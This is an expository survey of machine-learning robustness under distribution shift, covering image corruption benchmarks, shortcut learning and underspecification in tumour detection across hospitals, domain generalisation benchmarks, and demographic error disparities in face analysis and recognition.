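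The models' ranking on clean images roughly predicted their ranking on corrupted images, but some models with similar clean accuracy switched places. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, and the same was true of ResNet-18 compared with VGG-19.

Removing noise from the pictures before classifying them did not necessarily help. When Hendrycks and Dietterich did this with a standard program, ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the program also removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise. They also made a companion test, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which a picture changes very slightly from frame to frame. When the picture's scale changed gradually, ResNet-18 gave different answers for neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

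### Texture, shape and fine detail

One explanation for why networks make so many errors on damaged images that barely trouble people is that networks identify objects by surface texture, which noise and snow easily spoil, while people go by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50.

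Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only examine patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of an animal. The right class was still among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. They then repainted every training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the class. Even after training on these repainted pictures, the small-patch network had the right class in its top five for only 10% of pictures repainted in this way.

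An ordinary ResNet-50 trained only on the repainted pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time. Training on both repainted and original pictures lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 and helped with 13 of the 15 corruptions, but reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The network trained only on repainted pictures did worse on blurred images than the one trained only on the originals, perhaps because paintings have many sharp edges.

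Later work disputes how strong the preference for texture is. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) retested ResNet-50 with redesigned images and measured its reliance on texture at 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original kind of test. It also found that more accurate models make more use of both texture and shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original claim outright, based on experiments that suppressed selected features in the images. Training on repainted pictures helps regardless, but the explanation for why it helps depends on how this dispute is resolved.

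Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, offer an account that does not rely on shape. Any picture can be broken down into wave patterns, with low frequencies carrying broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carrying edges, grain and other fine detail. Networks can use either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on pictures stripped of all but high-frequency detail, which was almost invisible to people, and it still classified half of such pictures correctly.

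This helps explain which corruptions affect networks in similar ways. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so noise, which is spread evenly across frequencies, swamps the fine detail, while blur removes it. Fog and loss of contrast mostly alter the low frequencies. A network that learns to ignore fine detail should therefore become more accurate on noisy images and less accurate on foggy ones, and it did. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, its corrupted version.

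| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 68% | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| With Gaussian noise added | 94% | 92% | 72% | 57% | 83% |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 78% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Adding noise during training raised average accuracy across the corruptions by six points, even though accuracy on low-contrast pictures fell by 25 points. Yin and colleagues also tested *AutoAugment*, a varied mixture of image edits that a program had selected for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast edits so that the network would not train on corruptions used in the test. This version beat ordinary training on all but one of the corruptions and had the highest average, though noise training remained better against noise such as shot noise.

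The frequency account is incomplete, though. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy in the thickest fog dropped from 74% to 46%, even though the frequency account implies that this training should have helped it cope with fog.

Noise also weakens the link between clean and corrupted accuracy. For CIFAR-10 models tested on images with added fog, Miller and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between the two, with an R² of 0.990. With Gaussian noise the R² was 0.44, among the lowest of all the corruptions. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in real images. The relationship was also closer to linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. Even so, anyone choosing a model for a camera that works in poor light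 should test the candidates on noisy images rather than rank them by their clean scores.

### Do the gains carry over to real photographs?

By 2020, training on altered pictures (data augmentation) had greatly reduced errors on ImageNet-C. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) combined two methods, neither of which uses any of the 15 test corruptions. AugMix chains together random simple edits, and DeepAugment passes each picture through an image-processing network whose internal workings have been deliberately disturbed. Together they cut ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 53.6, while its error on clean images rose only slightly, from 23.9% to 24.2%.

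These corruptions are artificial, and robustness to them may not carry over to new photographs. Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness to computer-made corruptions with their effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2. The correlation was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Several models had high effective robustness on corrupted pictures but little or none on the new photographs. Some corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average across all corruptions, but models trained on blurred pictures gained no substantial effective robustness on the new photographs.

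Hendrycks and colleagues replied with new test sets. They collected 1,000 naturally blurred photographs from Flickr and created ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They also trained networks to recognise types of business from street photographs of North American shopfronts, then tested them on photographs from France. The table shows the error rates of ResNet-50 under different kinds of training.

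| Training | Synthetic blur | Real blur | Renditions | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% | 63.9% | 56.7% |
| Repainted pictures | 61% | 56.7% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 53.2% | – |

The training methods rank in nearly the same order on real blur as on synthetic blur, which supports using ImageNet-C to choose between them. However, ImageNet-C predicts the size of the gain poorly. The combined method reduced error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by seven on real blur.

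The renditions are harder for Taori and colleagues to explain, because the combined method cut the error by almost 11 points without improving accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same objects. They accept this result and calculate that the method has 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. The shopfronts support their view. Testing on photographs from France roughly doubled the error from 27%, and no method made much difference. Photographs from earlier years or an older camera caused almost no loss of accuracy, so the methods had little to correct.

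The two groups disagree less than their papers suggest. Training on distorted images helps when the change affects texture or image quality, as blur and embroidery do. The ImageNet-V2 photographs are undamaged, so there was little reason to expect this training to help with them. It also doesn't teach a network what a French pharmacy looks like. A developer can reasonably cite a good ImageNet-C score as evidence about how a model will perform with a dirty lens, but the score provides very little evidence about how it will perform in a new country.

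One set of blurred photographs is weak evidence for the 11 corruptions that are not blurs. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models that label each part of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian or another category, all trained on the same clear-weather dataset. It compared their results on synthetic corruptions with their results on real photographs taken in bad weather and at night. The correlation was very strong, and stronger still when each model was judged by its worst corruption. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports positive correlations for individual conditions, such as artificial and real snow. These comparisons lack the adjustment for clean accuracy that Taori and colleagues insist on, so part of the agreement may come from better models doing better everywhere. This possibility matters for explaining robustness, but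 much less for choosing a model.

### Driving systems and vision-language models

For driving software, the choice of system can depend heavily on the weather. *RESBev* (2026) tested four systems that turn camera images into an overhead map of the car's surroundings. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, as a percentage of the area covered by either. The corruptions are artificial and set to the highest of three severities.

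| System | Clean | Snow | Camera failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| LSS | 33.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

SimpleBEV leads BEVFormer by nine points on clean images but scores about half as much in snow. A buyer who compared only the clean-image scores would pick the wrong system for a snowy region, though neither system's snow score would be good enough for driving. The add-on proposed in *RESBev* raised the snow scores to 33.8 for SimpleBEV and 38.9 for BEVFormer, with almost no effect on clean images. *DRIVE-C* (2026) provides a public test of this kind for car cameras, with 12 corruptions at five severities in settings from car parks to motorways.

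Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from huge collections of web images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found them fairly robust to many common corruptions, though less so to noise, snow and some kinds of blur. Their robustness presumably comes from the bad photographs already in those collections. A result in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) fits this explanation. It compared SynCLR, trained on computer-generated images that lack such flaws, with MoCo v3, trained on real ones. SynCLR was more accurate on clean photographs (80.5% against 76.7%) but less accurate under shot noise (43.2% against 57.1%).

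If web data already include blurred and compressed images, the 2019 corruptions no longer test models on unfamiliar input. Newer benchmarks test for other weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that vision-language models are especially sensitive to resampling and to geometric changes, such as those that resizing or warping an image can cause. Accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to which models are sensitive. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test with 14 corruptions on seven benchmarks in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

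Steady accuracy on corrupted images can also be misleading. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that on many multiple-choice questions, models give almost the same answers however badly the image is damaged. A benchmark full of such questions will show little loss of accuracy whether or not the models are robust. The paper's test, BENCH-C, selects questions on which corruption makes a difference. It also records changes in the probabilities a model assigns to the options, since the probability of the correct answer can fall a lot before the model gets the question wrong.

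## Tumour detection in a hospital the model has never seen

Breast cancer often spreads first to nearby lymph nodes, so pathologists examine thin slices of these nodes under a microscope. Software that marks suspicious tissue could save them time, but its developers can usually get training slides from only a few hospitals. Camelyon17-WILDS, one of the ten datasets in the WILDS collection, tests whether a tumour detector works at a hospital that supplied no training slides. Unlike ImageNet models, which kept their order on new photographs, tumour detectors change order at the new hospital, and their accuracy at the training hospitals is a poor guide to their accuracy there.

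### Five hospitals and fifty slides

The slides come from five hospitals in the Netherlands, ten from each, and pathologists marked the tumours on them by hand. One slide can fill several gigabytes, so Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 × 96 pixels. The model decides whether the central part of a patch contains any tumour. Laboratories dye the tissue to make the cells visible, and the colours vary between hospitals, as do the scanners and the patients.

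| Part of the dataset | Source | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 slides from three hospitals | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same 30 slides | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | 10 slides from a fourth hospital | 34,904 |
| OOD test | 10 slides from a fifth hospital | 85,054 |

Developers use validation data to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. In each part of the dataset, half the patches from each hospital contain tumour, so guessing scores 50%. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most unusual, so the result describes a hard case rather than the average new hospital.

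The patches used for the ID score come from the slides that the model trained on, so the score does not show how the model would do on new patients at the same three hospitals. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) uses the same dataset but avoids this problem by putting different patients in the training, validation and internal test sets.

All the WILDS datasets follow one scheme. Each example belongs to a *domain*, such as a hospital, a camera or a country, and each domain d has its own distribution P(d). The training and test data are two mixtures of these:

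training data = sum over domains of q(d) × P(d)

test data = sum over domains of q′(d) × P(d)

Here q(d) and q′(d) are domain d's shares of the training and test data. The fifth hospital's share is 0 in training and 1 in the test. Koh and colleagues call a split *domain generalisation* when no domain appears in both the training and test data. In other WILDS datasets, every test domain also appears in training and only the shares change. The satellite images combine the two designs, since the test photographs come from later years but the same regions.

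The number of domains affects how widely a result applies. For wildlife cameras, Koh and colleagues randomly split 323 cameras into 243 for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing, so the test score estimates accuracy on a typical new camera. The tumour data cover only five hospitals, and the test hospital was chosen because its images look unusual, so the test score cannot estimate accuracy at a typical new hospital.

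In the wildlife test, the size of the drop also depends on the score used. Average accuracy fell only from 75.7% on familiar cameras to 71.6% on new ones, while macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Koh and colleagues prefer macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones. For each species, it combines the share of photographs the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that species.

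### How much accuracy the models lost

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 network ten times, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. On average, the ten networks correctly classified 93.2% of ID validation patches, 84.9% of patches from the fourth hospital and 70.3% from the fifth.

The change of hospital may not explain the whole difference between 93.2% and 70.3%, because the fifth hospital's slides might be harder for any model. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with another WILDS dataset, where the task is to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, and even a model trained there has difficulty telling crowded plants apart.

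A fairer comparison keeps the test images fixed and changes the training data. Koh and colleagues moved one randomly chosen slide from the fifth hospital into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that the network had struggled mostly because it lacked examples from that hospital, not because the slides were too hard for this kind of network. The 12-point gain probably understates the effect of the shift, since one slide provides little to learn from. Having a pathologist label even one local slide for further training may therefore be well worth the effort for a hospital about to install such a system. Results varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points across the ten runs.

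### Equal scores at home, unequal scores elsewhere

Miller and colleagues trained many network designs and some simpler models on the same data. Models with about 95% in-distribution (ID) accuracy had out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95%, so ID accuracy was not enough to identify which of them would work at a new hospital.

The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to such models has a slope of 0.373 and an intercept of 0.046 on probit axes. It predicts an OOD accuracy of about 70% for a model with 90% ID accuracy and about 75% for one with 95%. This five-point gain at the training hospitals therefore corresponds to a gain of about five points at the new one on average, but models with the same ID accuracy can differ by 45 points in OOD accuracy.

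Some of this spread comes from the random seed. When Koh and colleagues changed only the seed, out-of-distribution test accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Averaging ten runs should reduce that to about 2 points (6.4 ÷ √10). But Miller and colleagues still found a wide spread after averaging each model over ten runs, so the models must also differ in ways that persist from run to run.

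D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named this problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. A test set from the same hospitals cannot distinguish these models, however large it is. The developer's choice among them is therefore arbitrary, even if it looks like a choice of the best model.

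Underspecification differs from overfitting, which ordinary testing reveals because an overfitted model does badly on new patches from the training hospitals. An underspecified training procedure can produce two models that both do well on those patches, only one of which also does well at the next hospital. Koh and colleagues found that some of their runs produced good models for the fifth hospital, but the training and validation data gave no reliable way to identify them. They therefore ask anyone submitting results on this dataset to train with ten seeds, rather than the three that most WILDS datasets require.

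Miller and colleagues tried to reduce the variation. Starting from networks already trained on ImageNet did not bring ID and OOD accuracy into closer agreement. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

They also suspected that the patches resemble one another too much. The fifth hospital supplied 85,054 patches but only ten slides, and a model confused by the colour of one slide may get thousands of patches wrong together. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent examples that n such patches are worth:

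effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

m is the number of patches per slide and r is the correlation between errors on patches from the same slide. If r were only 0.1, 85,054 patches would be equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and the standard error for a model with 70% accuracy would be 4.6 points instead of 0.16. The value of r is invented, but Miller and colleagues saw a similar effect when they filled CIFAR-10 sets with altered copies of a few images. Copies in the test set increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than copies in the training set did.

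### A toy model of a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to distinguish cows from camels. If most of the cows in the training images stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, the model may classify any animal on grass as a cow.

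A toy case with two yes-or-no features makes the harm easy to calculate. Feature A is correct 90% of the time in every hospital. Feature B is correct 95% of the time in the training hospitals but 50% of the time elsewhere.

| Rule | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow A | 90% | 90% |
| Follow A or B at random, half the time each | 92.5% | 70% |
| Always follow B | 95% | 50% |

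If A and B make their mistakes independently, no combination of them beats B alone on the training data, because B is more likely to be right when they disagree. A training procedure that selects only for the highest accuracy will therefore settle on B, and B will also score highest on a random test split. Across the three rules, each extra point of ID accuracy comes with a loss of eight points of OOD accuracy.

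Now suppose that B is right only 90% of the time in the training hospitals. A and B then have equal ID accuracy, and which one a network uses may depend on something as minor as the random seed. This is the simplest form of underspecification. More training data of the same kind will not help, because the two features are equally accurate on that data.

The toy example shows how equal ID scores can hide different OOD scores, but it does not establish what went wrong in the tumour detectors. If one training hospital had supplied mostly tumour patches, the colour of its stain would have been a shortcut to the label. Koh and colleagues prevented this by balancing tumour and normal patches within each hospital, so a patch's hospital gives no clue to its label.

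The individual slides are not balanced, and some contain much more tumour than others. A network could gain a little accuracy by recognising a slide, and this would also raise its score on the ID validation patches, which come from the same slides. It could also have learned that a certain shade of purple means tumour, which might hold in three hospitals and fail in a fourth that uses stronger dye. A detector that called every patch from the fifth hospital a tumour would score exactly 50%. Both explanations are guesses, but the evidence supports staining as the main difference between the hospitals. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on the same slides in which training with altered stain colours closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. That remedy works if the developer knows beforehand what will change.

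ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted so that colour predicts the label, is a closer counterpart to the toy example. In the version described in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), the relationship between colour and label is positive in two domains and reversed in the third. The standard methods did well on the first two domains and badly on the third. Adding a domain in which colour predicted the label slightly less well left a large gap in accuracy, but adding one in which the relationship was reversed made accuracy much more even. So extra training domains help if they contradict the shortcut, and a fourth hospital with the same practices as the first three may add little.

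### Do special training methods help?

Each training patch is labelled with its hospital, so a developer could use the labels to discourage the network from relying on anything peculiar to one hospital. Koh and colleagues tried three methods that do this. CORAL penalises a network if its internal features have different averages or correlations in different hospitals. IRM penalises features for which the best final decision rule differs between hospitals. Group DRO concentrates on the training hospital with the highest loss, whereas standard training minimises the average loss over all training examples.

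| Training method | ID validation | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

None of the three beat standard training at the fifth hospital. CORAL was more accurate than standard training on both sets of validation data but almost 11 percentage points less accurate on the test data from the fifth hospital. A buyer who had tested the models at one new hospital, the fourth, would have had a slight reason to prefer CORAL, which would have been the wrong choice for the fifth. Koh and colleagues point out that a trial at a single outside hospital may not be enough.

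Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) had reported a similar result on a wider range of problems. They suspected that many reported gains came from unequal experimental conditions, so they built a common test bed, DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine methods. Standard training, carefully implemented, matched or beat the best published results across the datasets.

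Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also drew attention to the choice of validation data. Domain generalisation methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, that a developer must choose. The developer can judge these settings on held-out data from the training domains, on a whole domain left out of training, or on labelled data from the test domain. The last option uses information that a developer would not have before deployment. DomainBed compares methods under all three selection rules, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method without a selection rule as incomplete.

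The choice of validation data can matter considerably in tumour detection. When Koh and colleagues chose settings and stopping points by ID validation accuracy, models trained the standard way scored 98.7% on ID patches and 65.8% at the fifth hospital. When they used the fourth hospital for these choices instead, ID accuracy fell to 93.2%, but accuracy at the fifth hospital rose to 70.3%. The choice made little difference on most of the other WILDS datasets where they made this comparison.

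Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the usual procedure may still leak information about the test data in less obvious ways. They recommend testing on several unseen domains.

Special methods do work in some settings. On a WILDS dataset for detecting abusive online comments, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The training data included all the groups, so the method could give more weight to those it served worst. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that such methods suit shortcuts that are simple and change strongly between domains, like the colour of a digit, and help less when the shift is subtle. On ColoredMNIST with 500 training examples, standard training reached 69% OOD accuracy and IRM 72%, while a model given the digits in grey reached 82%. With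 2,000 examples, they reached 90%, 91% and 93%, so adding data achieved most of what IRM was meant to achieve.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) found that wrong labels make standard training rely more on shortcuts. Several special training methods resisted this in artificial experiments, but this did not reliably lead to higher accuracy on real datasets.

### Are the benchmarks testing the wrong shifts?

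If shortcuts are so harmful, it is odd that standard training does so well in these comparisons and that better ID accuracy so often comes with better OOD accuracy. Perhaps real shifts seldom turn shortcuts against the model. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the benchmarks instead. In their view, most of them lack the kind of shift that would make a shortcut harmful, so they cannot show whether a model is robust to it. (Robustness here means not depending on shortcuts, which is a wider sense than coping with blurred or reworded inputs.)

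They derive a necessary and sufficient condition for a shift to expose reliance on shortcuts. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one version in words: the shortcut's relationship with the label must reverse in the new data, or become weak enough compared with the noise.

A small calculation shows what "weak enough" means. Suppose a detector adds up two measurements and reports a tumour if the total is positive. The first reflects the disease and averages +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue, everywhere. The second is a shortcut with the same averages in the training hospitals, but in a new hospital it averages +m for tumour and −m for normal tissue. If both measurements have independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1, then

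accuracy with the shortcut = Φ((1 + m) ÷ √2)

accuracy without it = Φ(1) = 84.1%

| Strength of the shortcut (m) | With the shortcut | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.2 | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| −1, reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The two detectors are equally accurate in the new hospital when m is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Above that value, the detector with the shortcut is more accurate there as well as in training. When m is 0.7, its accuracy is almost four points lower than in training but still higher than the other detector's. A benchmark with this shift would show a drop in accuracy and still give higher scores to models that use the shortcut. Koh and colleagues selected the WILDS datasets for their large drops, but by this argument a large drop does not guarantee that a dataset tests for shortcuts.

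Salaudeen and colleagues prove that when their condition holds, accuracy on the line disappears. A benchmark that shows the line therefore fails the condition, and they call it misspecified. They found that most of the leading datasets they examined show the line. According to Stanford HAI, these datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, and the team advises researchers to prefer benchmarks without the line and not to average results across datasets.

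The proof does not establish the converse, that a benchmark without a line must contain a harmful shortcut. The line can also vanish for other reasons, such as a test set with too few independent slides. Camelyon17-WILDS lacks a line, but its scatter does not follow the steady downward trend of the toy model, in which higher ID accuracy always meant lower OOD accuracy.

As Baek and colleagues mention, other researchers had already observed downward trends. They may be rarely seen partly because of how experiments select their models. If every model comes from a standard training procedure, all of them may depend on the shortcut to about the same degree, and the more accurate ones will be better everywhere. The trade-off becomes visible only if the comparison includes models that depend on the shortcut less. In the toy case, an experimenter who never trained a model to follow feature A would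 not discover that giving up five points of ID accuracy could gain 40 points elsewhere. Even simple linear models can produce an inverse correlation.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal and colleagues (2025) describe how noisy data can also produce a negative correlation when combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer. To fit a wrongly labelled example, a model has to use something other than the real signs of disease, and it can use these irrelevant features. This may do little harm until those features change. Tumour patches could contain such labelling errors, because a single pixel of tumour in the central area makes the label positive, so a slightly misplaced outline could change it. It is unknown whether this affected the Camelyon models.

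Pooling unlike cases can also produce a positive trend. Suppose the shortcut still works in 60% of the new examples and misleads in the other 40%. Model P scores 85% on the first group and 70% on the second, for an average of 79%. Model Q, which has higher ID accuracy, scores 95% and 60%, for an average of 81%. Q appears to generalise better, although it is ten points worse on the examples where the shortcut misleads.

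In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for such groups. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of the OOD test set, on which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Such a search would find some subsets by chance, and selecting examples that better models get wrong can easily create a downward trend. The finding is more convincing because the examples in a subset also shared a recognisable meaning. An overall OOD score does not show a buyer whether the local patients resemble one of these subsets.

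Defenders of the existing benchmarks can reply that a test should contain the shifts that systems meet in use, which is why Koh and colleagues built WILDS. They accept that artificial shifts such as recoloured digits are useful for controlled experiments, but note that success on them may not carry over to real shifts. If shortcuts usually keep some of their value when a system moves to a new place, then accuracy on the line reflects how real shifts behave, and a benchmark that excluded shifts that show this pattern would be too pessimistic. Miller and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal, only that it holds for some shifts and that a practitioner who has seen it once can reasonably expect it in similar ones.

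This reply is good on forecasting but weak on safety. A benchmark that resembles ordinary use can show that a detector will probably do well at the next hospital, but not what it will do when a shortcut fails, and a missed tumour matters even if such failures are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues partly meet the demand for realism by recommending datasets built around natural upheavals, such as a pandemic, which change the relationship between a shortcut and the label without researchers intervening.

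Neither side can say how often a hospital will meet a harmful shift, because both count benchmarks, which are not a random sample of the places where people use these systems. The hospital also cannot count on detecting a harmful shift without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which provides 1,444 trained models for comparing methods of predicting OOD accuracy, points out that earlier studies rarely tested these methods on domain generalisation datasets and left the methods' limits unclear. The hospital's safest course is to have pathologists label some of its own tissue before relying on the software. Labelling a hundred patches from each of ten slides would test the software better than labelling a thousand from one slide.

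## Face analysis and speech recognition: error rates by demographic group

Tumour detectors can lose accuracy when used at a new hospital. Software that analyses faces or transcribes speech can be far less accurate for some people than for others, even in the same place on the same day.

### Gender Shades

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold software that labels a photographed face as male or female. Their documentation didn't give accuracy on any public benchmark, and such figures would not have been much help in judging accuracy on darker-skinned faces, because the benchmarks contained so few of them. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of one benchmark, Adience, and 79.6% of another, IJB-A, which its makers had designed to be geographically diverse. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned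 women.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of six parliaments, all with a high share of women. Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa supplied most of the darker-skinned faces, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden most of the lighter-skinned ones. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly because a label based on a photograph can easily be off by one type. They labelled people as women or men from names, titles and appearance, using only two categories because the products they tested did.

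Combining skin type with gender gives four intersectional groups. The table shows each system's overall accuracy, then its error rate on each group.

| System | Overall accuracy | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
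| Share of the test set | | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each system's errors. Measuring errors by gender or skin type alone would have understated how poorly the systems performed on this group. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, roughly half its rate for darker-skinned women. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so testing it only on men would have shown no disadvantage for darker skin.

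All three products would have looked better on the older benchmarks. If each group's error rate stayed the same but the test set had IJB-A's demographic mix, accuracy would be 97.8% for Microsoft, 96.7% for Face++ and 94.9% for IBM. The ranking is unchanged, but Face++ would overtake Microsoft on a test set with enough darker-skinned men, because it is more accurate for that group.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the higher error rates for darker-skinned women. They repeated the analysis using South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and included 91 lighter-skinned people. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, and Microsoft's classifier made no errors on anyone else. Photograph quality therefore cannot explain most of the gap. The study cannot separate the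 effect of skin colour from that of face shapes, hairstyles or make-up common among these women, which the companies' training data may also have lacked. It also used well-lit portraits of people facing the camera, so errors on ordinary snapshots could be more frequent.

### The companies' response

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen most, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points according to a summary of the results. Microsoft's error rate for this group therefore fell from 20.8% to at most 3.1%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) attributes Microsoft's improvement to more balanced training data.

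The follow-up also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon had an overall error rate of 8.66% but misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and the figures for Kairos were 6.60% and 22.50%. These rates are similar to the 2017 results of the companies that had since improved. This suggests that being named publicly led the others to improve, though Amazon and Kairos may have differed from them in other ways too. The improvement was also measured on the original set of portraits, and testing on new faces would have better shown how far it generalised.

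### Recognising a person is a different task

Gender Shades did not test face recognition, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares the two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold the operator has chosen, the software reports a match.

Face recognition can make two kinds of error. In a *false match*, photographs of two different people score above the similarity threshold for a match. In a *false non-match*, two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. On a phone, a false non-match locks out the owner, while a false match lets in a stranger. In a police search, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists had counted at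 least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved mistaken face recognition, mostly of Black people. Many of these cases also involved blurred photographs or careless police work.

A dispute over Amazon's facial recognition software shows how much the threshold matters. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that the software had matched 28 members of Congress, disproportionately people of colour, to police photographs of other people. Amazon replied that the test had used the default threshold of 80%, whereas its documentation recommended 99% for police work. It also suggested that the collection of police photographs might have caused the imbalance. The ACLU answered that a default producing such results is itself dangerous. The result did depend on the threshold, but a police force that kept the default would get the ACLU's error rate.

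### What NIST has measured since 2019

In 2019 NIST published a study of how face recognition accuracy varies with sex, age and race or country of birth. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to ID Tech Wire, an industry news site. Most were more accurate for some groups than for others. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), reports more false matches among women, East Asians, Africans, the old and the very young. But the size of the differences varied greatly between algorithms. Some Chinese algorithms had low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that training data is one cause of the differences.

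False non-match rates vary less between groups than false match rates do, and depend more on the quality of the photograph. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's page of ongoing results, gives two examples: a dark-skinned person photographed in poor light, and a very tall person photographed by a camera that hasn't been adjusted for their height. False matches can occur even when both photographs are perfect.

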